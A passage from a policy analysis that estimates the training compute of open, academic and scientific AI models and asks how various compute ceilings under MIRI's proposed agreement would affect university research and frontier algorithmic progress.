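Single universities and small labs also train models from scratch. Stanford's campus cluster recently trained a model called PSI-32B on 192 H100s, according to Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in a day and a half and 10^23 in about two weeks.

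*Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model with about 2 billion parameters that a self-described "poor lab" trained on RTX 5090s, a graphics card sold to gamers, in about 22,500 GPU hours for about $5,000. An RTX 5090 peaks at roughly 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the run used around 7 × 10^21 FLOP if the cards averaged about 40% of peak. That is less than a factor of two below the start of MIRI's approval band, which is meant to start above what hobbyists could reach by accident.

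### When further training counts

MIRI's separate ceiling on post-training would catch some projects that its main ceiling spares. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so it may use no more than 10^23 FLOP. The second version of Apertus would have broken that rule. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, taught the original models to handle images and sound by continuing their pre-training. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion more tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion:

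6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

If the agreement had begun between the two releases, the consortium could have kept using both original models but could not have upgraded either one in this way.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model generates many practice answers and is then trained on them. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B, the post-training specific to that version took about 97,000 GPU hours. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the ceiling. But Morrison and colleagues also report that the parameter updates processed only 18.7 billion tokens, or about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Nearly all the rest of the work was inference, to generate the answers. The 40% assumption is probably too generous here as well, since the chips doing the updates were idle about three-quarters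 of the time. The run could be far below the ceiling or somewhat above it, depending on whether an authority counts the compute used to generate the practice answers.

How strict a ceiling is depends on what counts as one experiment. According to the same accounting, Ai2 used 8.34 million GPU hours to develop the whole Olmo 3 family, and 82% went on trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings. The total is eight times what the largest single run used. If an authority added together all the runs that led to one model, a ceiling of 10^24 would be almost ten times stricter than if it applied to each run separately.

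### Open-weight models from companies

Most of the larger open-weight models from companies took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3 and higher figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. They estimate that 50 to 100 models, open and closed, had passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

Newer releases use more compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, which works out to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped it by a small margin. It would also have stopped Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

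Small models can also take a lot of compute to train, because companies now use far more text than before. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, that comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's ceiling, even though the finished model runs on a single graphics card. The 4-billion-parameter version comes to about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Academic work often starts from models like these. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) trains a robot controller, starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that can also process images. The largest stage of the robot training used 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so every ceiling considered here would allow it. The text pre-training behind the Qwen3 model used more than 20,000 times as much. Under a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, the robotics group could keep using the existing Qwen3 model, but nobody could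 legally train a successor in the same way.

### Scientific models

Scientific models span almost the whole range, and the largest are in biology. The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company EvolutionaryScale reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped both, but ESM3 exceeds it by only 7%, so EvolutionaryScale could probably have trained a slightly smaller version with little loss.

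Many important scientific models take much less compute to train. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, trained for about eleven days on 128 cores of an older Google chip, the TPU v3, using roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. GraphCast, the same company's weather model, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips of the next generation, using roughly 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed both, while a ceiling of 10^21 would have stopped both.

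Universities' physics and health models are often smaller still. The largest particle-physics model in *Predict before you train* (2026) used 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. *OpenMHC* (2026) compares models trained on data from wearable devices. The longest training run it lists took about 45 GPU hours, which would be about 2 × 10^19 FLOP on an A100.

Compute estimates based on GPU hours can be badly wrong for scientific work. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes models of human brain tissue trained on the German supercomputer JUPITER. Pre-training took about 316,000 GPU hours, which would be 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The team counted the operations and found 9.4 × 10^22, about a fifth of that estimate. The totals for projects on Isambard-AI are also based on GPU hours and may be too high for the same reason. The counted total is still nine times the lower limit of the approval band, but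 it covers every pre-training run in the study, and a single run would have used less.

A ceiling applies equally to all these models, whether they process DNA or conversation. But MIRI's agreement would allow exemptions for safe, specialised applications, so some of the scientific models above the ceiling might still be permitted.

### Ceilings from 10^20 to 10^26

Each row of this table lists projects that a ceiling at that level would forbid but the next higher ceiling would allow. Each ceiling would also forbid every project in the rows below it.

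| Ceiling (FLOP) | Would forbid | Would spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | Largest particle-physics model (3.4 × 10^20) | Robot training on top of Qwen3 (3.6 × 10^19); wearable-device models (2 × 10^19) |
| 10^21 | AlphaFold 2 (3 × 10^21); Puro-2B (7 × 10^21); GraphCast (8.5 × 10^21) | All the particle-physics models |
| 10^22 | Pythia 12B (2.2 × 10^22); Hubble 8B (2.4 × 10^22); Delphi's largest run (9 × 10^22) | AlphaFold 2, Puro-2B and GraphCast |
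| 10^23 | Snowball (1.2 × 10^23); BLOOM (3.9 × 10^23); Apertus 8B (7.2 × 10^23); Qwen3 4B (8.6 × 10^23) | Pythia, Hubble, Delphi and the brain-tissue models |
| 10^24 | ESM3 (1.07 × 10^24); Olmo 3 32B (1.5 × 10^24); Qwen3 8B (1.7 × 10^24); Evo 2 (2.2 × 10^24); Marin 535B (2.5 × 10^24); gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24); Apertus 70B (6.7 × 10^24) | BLOOM, Snowball and Apertus 8B |
| 10^25 | Inkling (1.1 × 10^25); Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Every fully open and scientific model named here |
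| 10^26 | None of these projects; only the largest runs of frontier companies | Everything in the rows above |

Reducing a ceiling from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore not directly affect universities and non-profits, though they would lose access to new open-weight models of Inkling's size. Of these reductions, the one to 10^24 would hurt fully open models most. Below 10^23, most of the projects at risk are experiments run to learn something about training, and few people would use the finished models for anything else.

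### What ends at 10^22 and below

Researchers can answer some questions about AI only by training a model from scratch, usually several times with one thing changed. Pythia is the standard example. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and saved copies throughout training. Researchers can use these copies to see when an ability appears and whether it appears at the same point in larger models. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would have ruled out the two largest sizes, and one of 10^21 FLOP would have ruled out five of the eight.

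Hubble applies the same method to memorisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. It trains pairs of models that differ only in whether the training text contains certain planted passages, such as invented biographies and extracts from books. It does this with 100 billion tokens and again with 500 billion, and finds that a model is less likely to memorise a passage that makes up a smaller share of its training text. For models with 8 billion parameters, the shorter run uses 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP and the longer one 2.4 × 10^22. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would have ruled out the longer run, and so the comparison at that size, but would still have allowed the comparison for models with 1 billion parameters. Under a low ceiling, researchers can often still establish a result in small models but can't test whether it holds for larger ones.

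Safety research has similar needs. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether removing text about biological weapons from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Each full run used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice a ceiling of 10^22. No study of existing models could replace the experiment, because the researchers needed a model that had never seen the text. The Apertus team planted material in its training data for research on memorisation and on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training text.

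#### Scaling laws

Scaling studies would lose their most informative runs first. Researchers fit a scaling law to many small runs, then test its prediction with a much larger one. *Meta Models* (2026) gives the sizes of Delphi's 88 runs. The 81 used for fitting range from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Of the seven that test the predictions, three are at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would stop one of the 88 runs, and a ceiling of 10^21 would stop four.

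The loss of those few runs matters less if the formulas can be trusted. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller runs, reports that the team predicted the final error of the largest run to within 0.2% from runs that used 300 times less compute. If such predictions were always that good, a ceiling would do little harm to this field, because researchers could calculate the results of the runs it prohibited.

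Researchers can confirm a prediction of a run's result only by carrying out the run. *Meta Models* tests its own method for predicting a run's result from its settings, and found average errors of 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. The error grew more than fivefold between 10^22 and 10^23, though this could be a fluke because there was only one run at the largest size. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would have ruled out that run, and the increase would not have been found.

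Other scaling studies follow the same pattern. *Skaling* (2026) fits its formulas partly to a set of 134 runs, none above 10^21 FLOP, and tests them on three further runs near 10^22. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses Delphi and a public set of 149 runs, the largest of which used 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Ceilings would also restrict these studies more if an authority added together the compute of their runs. *Skaling* uses a second set of 404 runs, none above 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, but the 302 used for fitting total about 5 × 10^22.

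#### Data and design studies

Research on training data follows a similar pattern at a smaller scale. *LinMix* (2026) studies which mixture of sources, such as web pages, code and books, produces the best language model. The team trained more than 7,000 models with at most 100 million parameters each, used them to predict the best mixtures, and then tested those mixtures on larger models.

| Runs in *LinMix* | Arithmetic for one run | FLOP per run |
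| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 7,000 tiny models | at most 6 × 100 million × 3.2 billion | up to 1.9 × 10^18 |
| 34 models with 1 billion parameters | 6 × 1 billion × 32 billion | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| 10 models with 4 billion parameters | 6 × 4 billion × 80 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 |

A ceiling of 10^22 would allow every run. A ceiling of 10^21 would stop the ten largest, and a ceiling of 10^20 would stop all 44 of the larger models, leaving thousands of predictions with no way to check them at a useful size.

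Comparisons between model designs can use little enough compute to fit under most ceilings. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, with diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens in a flexible order. Its main experiments use between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and a final test on ordinary models uses 3 × 10^20. A ceiling of 10^20 would stop only the final test. Results at that size may not hold for models a thousand times larger, and a low ceiling would make it harder to find out.

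#### Replication

A ceiling would prevent anyone from repeating earlier experiments that exceeded it. This would weaken the main advantage of fully open models, because nobody could legally follow the instructions for training Apertus 70B. Researchers can't always study published weights instead. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) released 16 of its models, but for another 48 runs it could publish only the recipes and results, so anyone who wants to examine those models has to train them again.

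Saved copies from the middle of training would help. *SwaFlow* (2026), a fully open set of models for studying how a newer kind of language model learns, includes copies from which other researchers can resume training, and the order of the training data. With these, a team could repeat one stretch of a long run without repeating the rest. Under MIRI's definitions, resuming a run from before the agreement would be post-training, so with approval it could use up to 10^23 FLOP. Developers who expect a ceiling therefore have a reason to save and publish many intermediate copies before it takes effect.

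### What continues

Theory needs no training runs and evaluation uses existing models, so a ceiling on training would not affect either, however low it was set. Most interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, would also be unaffected. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies how language models learn to turn their internal calculations into words. It uses saved copies of Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, plus some new 31-million-parameter models that are far too small for any of these ceilings to affect. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a national facility at Northeastern University that will let American researchers examine the internal computations of large models without training their own.

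Small-scale post-training would also continue. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make reasoning models more efficient. Its longest main run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, took 38 hours on eight H100s. At 40% utilisation that would be 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the true figure is probably lower because generating answers uses chips inefficiently. A ceiling of 10^21 FLOP would allow this run, but a ceiling of 10^20 might not.

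Even a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would leave the work in most academic papers on large models legal, since nearly half of these papers mainly run existing models and another third mainly adapt them. But much of this work depends on models trained above the ceiling. For example, *Learning to Read Out* relies on Pythia and OLMo 2, whose larger versions took more than 10^22 FLOP to train.

Researchers can use a fixed stock of models for a long time, even as it becomes dated. They were still using Pythia in October 2026, more than three years after its release. Academics would lose little if industry also kept using models that predate the agreement, because the stock would remain representative. But if companies obtained permission to build newer kinds of model, academics would be studying systems that fewer and fewer people used.

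### A ceiling that falls every year

The table of projects applies to a fixed ceiling. A government might instead want to lower the ceiling by a factor of three each year, to match the estimated fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Meanwhile, the compute available to universities would grow and eventually reach the falling ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP. The median project uses at most about 5 × 10^21, if its four A100s run without pause for four months, and suppose that this figure grows by 18% a year, like the capacity of American campus clusters. After *t* years the two are equal when:

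10^24 ÷ 3^t = 5 × 10^21 × 1.18^t

Dividing both sides by 5 × 10^21 and multiplying by 3^t gives:

200 = (3 × 1.18)^t = 3.54^t

t = ln 200 ÷ ln 3.54 ≈ 4.2 years

| Years | Ceiling (FLOP) | Median project (FLOP) | Newly forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^21 | Apertus 70B, Olmo 3 32B, Evo 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^21 | BLOOM, Apertus 8B |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7.0 × 10^21 | Snowball |
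| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8.2 × 10^21 | Delphi's largest run |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9.7 × 10^21 | Pythia 12B, Hubble 8B |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^22 | GraphCast, Puro-2B and the median project |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 | AlphaFold 2, the largest *LinMix* runs |

The median figure covers a whole project, so a project of that size would break the rule in the fifth year only if it put all its compute into one run or if an authority added its runs together. A week-long run on four A100s, which uses 3 × 10^20 FLOP today, would stay legal for a little over six years. If the approval band fell at the same rate, such a run would need permission in less than three years.

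Growth in academic compute has little effect on when the median project would reach the ceiling. If that growth stopped, the project would reach it after 4.8 years instead of 4.2. The rate of algorithmic progress, which MIRI thinks is already above threefold a year, matters much more. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, and the ceiling fell with it, the median project would reach the ceiling after about two years.

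MIRI argues that a ceiling should not have to fall like this, because its proposed agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues argue that capabilities depend on both compute and algorithms, so they could keep rising if only one were limited. If algorithms kept improving, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink by a factor of three each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

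A ceiling lowered on a fixed annual schedule would also be too high immediately after a sudden advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

If the research bans worked perfectly, the ceiling could stay at 10^24, and at 18% annual growth the median project would take about 32 years to reach it. If the bans only slowed progress, so that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.3 a year instead of 3, and the ceiling were lowered to match, the median project would reach it after about 12 years. Over a halt of several decades, even modest progress despite the bans would eventually affect ordinary research. The draft provides for monitoring the approval band partly to detect such algorithmic progress, and the head of the agreement's technical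 body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without further approval.

The bans would also harm university research, and much of the harm would be to small experiments that a high ceiling would allow. MIRI's draft counts architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters) and the selection of training data among the methods used to create frontier models. Studies like *LinMix* and comparisons of diffusion models with ordinary ones deal with these subjects, so an authority could restrict them even if no run exceeded 10^20 FLOP. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can be fairly narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, but they accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

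It is also hard to say how much algorithmic progress depends on work that would be banned. Marin, which grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year, developed a training recipe that, according to Hall, needs 6.7 times less compute than its earlier one in theory and 3.6 times less in practice. Much of that gain came from adopting mixtures of experts, which companies already used widely, so it overstates how much new knowledge a small team can contribute. It does suggest that published methods spread quickly to small groups. Under MIRI's agreement, a university could keep using existing methods but could not freely research new ones.

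## Would a ceiling that spares universities still slow frontier AI?

A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would slow frontier AI at first, because it would immediately stop the largest training runs at frontier companies. It would still allow every fully open and scientific model named so far. The slowing effect would fade as methods improved. Once developers could get the same result with a tenth of the compute, a legal run of 10^25 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 10^26.

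A ceiling would slow frontier AI more if researchers needed large experiments to find better methods, or if those methods worked well only in large models. Most of the methods behind two leading open models came from experiments small enough for a fairly strict ceiling to allow. But some of the biggest gains from those methods may appear only at large scale.

### How fast methods improve

The usual estimate is that the compute requirement falls threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on about 230 language models. The improvement from 2012 to 2023 compounds to roughly 22,000-fold.

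Newer estimates are often higher and no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, collects several whose error bars together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because few companies disclose how much compute they use, and partly because Ho's earlier model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given date. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

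Several estimates agree that LLM algorithmic progress is three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because some estimates measure the compute needed to train a model and others measure the cost of running it.

### What it cost to invent the methods in use

Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop such improvements in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at MIRI, whose agreement depends partly on the answer. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open-weight models of 2024. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. Where he could, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

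Many of the totals are small. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. Four A100s, the median set-up in recent language papers, could repeat them in about a day. The experiments for FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the transformer by moving less data in and out of GPU memory, used 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take the same four chips about two weeks.

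A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute. Most of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, for instance by dividing a model among many chips. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers can check the method with a few steps of training instead of a full run. But five of the nine innovations used more chip capacity than 16 H100s, and one used the equivalent of about 480. MIRI's hardware cap would have required supervision for those five, while a ceiling in FLOP would not have affected them.

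Among the other 27 innovations, the compute used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

Barnett counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

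His appendix also gives the date of each innovation and whether it came from a university or a company. Sorted that way, the numbers that fit under each cap are:

| Cap on a paper's total compute (FLOP) | All innovations (of 36) | From universities (of 7) | From companies (of 29) | Published in 2024 (of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | 14 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
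| 10^23 | 29 | 6 | 23 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 7 | 29 | 8 |

Universities produced six of the 18 innovations that took less than 10^21 FLOP, but only one of the 18 that took more. Because their contribution is concentrated in low-compute work, it is vulnerable to very low caps. Lowering the cap from 10^21 to 10^20 would have removed half of the universities' six innovations and only one of the companies' twelve. But companies also produced most of the low-compute innovations, so even stopping all university research would have left most of the list intact.

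#### Why the true effect could be smaller or larger

A per-experiment ceiling would have stopped less research than the table suggests, because Barnett compares each cap with all the compute in a paper. He lists 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for the Chinchilla study, in which Google DeepMind worked out how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models for it, so the average run used less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Researchers under a ceiling would also use less compute by running smaller tests and abandoning poor ideas sooner.

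Other gaps in the data make a ceiling look weaker than it might be. Papers rarely report failed experiments or early trials. Often, only later teams show that a method still works in much larger models, and Barnett counts that later work in only a few cases. His list also leaves out post-training and whatever closed companies have kept secret.

Ceilings may matter more in future. Only one of the eight innovations from 2024 used less than 10^22 FLOP in total, compared with 23 of the 28 earlier ones. If the trend continued, the median for innovations that need significant compute would reach about 10^24 FLOP, the level of MIRI's ceiling, in 2028. Barnett thinks caps at that level might then slow progress.

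This projection extends a trend from a few dozen papers, and the latest of them are a skewed sample. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, and developers tend to adopt and cite their own work. Companies that have large clusters also use them, so their experiments may have used much more compute than they needed.

### Do better methods work in small models?

Barnett's count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor improvement to training software. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much each innovation contributed to the 22,000-fold gain. They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

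Most of the changes mattered little. The tested changes had a combined effect of less than tenfold, and published estimates for others, such as better training data, added a further factor of less than ten. Together, the changes could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

A likely explanation comes from a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a test in a small model would understate its value in a large one.

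Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers supplies 352-fold of this, and the better balance between model size and data supplies another 3.7-fold. These factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

If that is right, much of what looks like steady discovery comes from developers applying a few good ideas with more compute each year. If compute were frozen, much of the measured progress would stop. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion and list regulation among the limits that could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

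A ceiling could also keep researchers from recognizing good ideas. A method that works well only at scale may look unimpressive in a small test. The opposite also happens often. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers who could not run the larger test would have trouble telling which methods work at scale.

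The evidence for this view comes from very small models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and none of the LSTM runs reached 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Ho also points out that AI models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

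Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and training models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better models and training methods reduced it only 3.7-fold. Researchers could still work on improving data under every ceiling discussed here, because they can often compare ways of filtering text in small models, as the *LinMix* team did, and all the ceilings would allow runs of 10^19 FLOP.

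Measured together, though, the improvements came to only 1.57-fold a year, well below the usual threefold. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to capture many of the gains, such as those from changes that keep large training runs stable. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. Their result is therefore a reasonable guide to progress under a very low ceiling but a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

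The transformer is consistent with both accounts. Its inventors needed only 4 × 10^19 FLOP by Barnett's estimate, but its full benefit came later, in runs thousands of times larger. A ceiling might therefore do little to prevent the next such discovery but still prevent anyone from getting most of its benefit. That benefit would become available if the ceiling lapsed or someone broke it, since the method would already be public.

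### What companies spend on experiments

AI companies behave as if experiments need a great deal of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the runs that produced released models accounted for only 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies, so the pattern isn't limited to frontier companies.

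The remainder includes experiments, but also synthetic data and models that the companies never released. It is also measured in money, and experiments usually waste more of a chip's capacity than a final run does. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of investor documents, which put the company's 2024 spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion.

A per-experiment ceiling would limit the size of these experiments but not their number. The roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final runs could have paid for 4,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, at about a million dollars each, or 450,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the company's planned 2026 compute spending, for all purposes, at about $50 billion.

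Larsen and Dean propose a cap on capabilities research that would cover this work. It counts experiments on algorithms and data, the generation of training data, and the use of AI models to assist with any of these. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Larsen and Dean admit that classifying jobs is difficult, but the cap would restrict a large programme of small experiments that a per-experiment ceiling would allow.

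Scarce compute might also change the kind of research companies do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that companies with little compute are more willing to try risky ideas that could greatly reduce how much they need, while those with the most tend to keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them more. If so, a ceiling would push the best-funded researchers to look for efficiency gains that would eventually make it ineffective.

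### How long each ceiling would hold

Suppose a ceiling took effect when the largest runs used 10^26 FLOP. The time until a legal run could match one of those runs depends on how fast the compute requirement falls:

years = log(10^26 ÷ ceiling) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Ceiling (FLOP) | At 1.57-fold a year (measured in small models) | At threefold a year (2024 estimate) | At tenfold a year (Ho's current guess) |
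| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10^24 | 10 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10^22 | 20 years | 8 years | 4 years |

These figures assume that the ceiling would not slow research itself. Barnett's results support that assumption for ceilings of 10^24 and 10^25, since all 36 innovations fit under both. By his count, a third of them would not fit under a ceiling of 10^22, so the times in the bottom row are probably too short.

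They are also too short at every level if the gains depend on scale. The combined gain that Gundlach and colleagues report rises from about 8-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, or roughly 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If the advantage of a successor to the transformer grew at the same rate, it would be about half as large at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^26, a fifth as large at 10^24 and about a thirtieth as large at 10^22. This extends a shaky extrapolation, but it shows why a low ceiling could be more effective than a count of the discoveries possible under it implies.

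The table also leaves out how much compute would have grown without a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A ceiling would prevent this growth in the largest training runs, so even after a legal run matched the old frontier, frontier AI could remain well behind where it would otherwise have been. But it would keep improving, and if it improved enough, a ceiling meant to prevent superintelligence for decades would have failed.

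A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would therefore probably hold back frontier AI for a few years. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP might delay it for decades if scale matters as much as Gundlach and colleagues think, or for less than ten years if it doesn't. How much scale matters affects the delay more under a low ceiling than under a high one, and nobody has yet repeated the key experiments at a larger scale.

### AI systems that choose experiments

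All these rates come from a period when people designed nearly all the experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models can design them. In each of eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, the model under test described an experiment, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model under test then chose the next experiment. This let them measure judgement separately from programming skill.

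Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks with the same coding system, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a comparable score with less than half the experimental compute on average, which made it 2.3 times as efficient. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

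Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one H100, or about 6 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so even a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP would allow every experiment in the study. A cluster at MIRI's hardware cap could run about 3,500 such attempts a year. Existing AI models would still be legal to use.

AI models' efficiency at reaching a given result in small experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

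Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, where a model can learn from one experiment to the next. Choosing what to work on is harder to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models found similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a good idea that the researchers had missed would score poorly.

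A researcher with the kind of efficiency that TasteVal measures might need half as many experiments, and so learn twice as much from a fixed budget, but couldn't use the savings to run one experiment above the ceiling. Better judgement would therefore speed up work on methods that show their value in small models, especially data filtering. Patel and Han note that much past progress in data filtering came from the kind of trial and error that an automated researcher could do. Better judgement would help less with methods that need testing at large scale, though an AI system might get around some of that limit by using small experiments to predict the results of large ones more accurately than people do.

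### No level does both jobs

Lowering a ceiling would harm university projects well before it stopped much of the innovation that needs little compute. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop the largest fully open models but none of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list. A ceiling of 10^22 would also stop some experiments on how training shapes a model, but two-thirds of the innovations would still be possible. Even a ceiling of 10^20, which would stop a university's particle-physics model, would allow 14 of them, including the transformer.

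Barnett takes this as a reason to combine compute caps with legal restrictions, not as proof that governments cannot control algorithmic progress. MIRI's agreement combines the two, and its bans on algorithmic research would also affect small university experiments. A ceiling could control algorithmic progress on its own only if it were low enough to stop experiments like the ones that produced the transformer, which means below 4 × 10^19 FLOP, an amount four A100s can perform in a day.

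## Would a ceiling narrow or widen the gap between universities and companies?

A ceiling by itself would narrow the gap between the largest experiment a company can run and the largest a university can. Companies could still afford thousands of times as many experiments as universities. If a ceiling entrenched companies, it would mostly be through the rules around it, such as permission to keep older and larger models, and the approval and supervision that MIRI's agreement would require.

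Most academic work on large models runs or adapts an existing model, usually one released by a company. A ceiling could therefore cut off the supply of new models for universities to study, even if it were too high to restrict any of their own experiments.

### How companies pulled ahead

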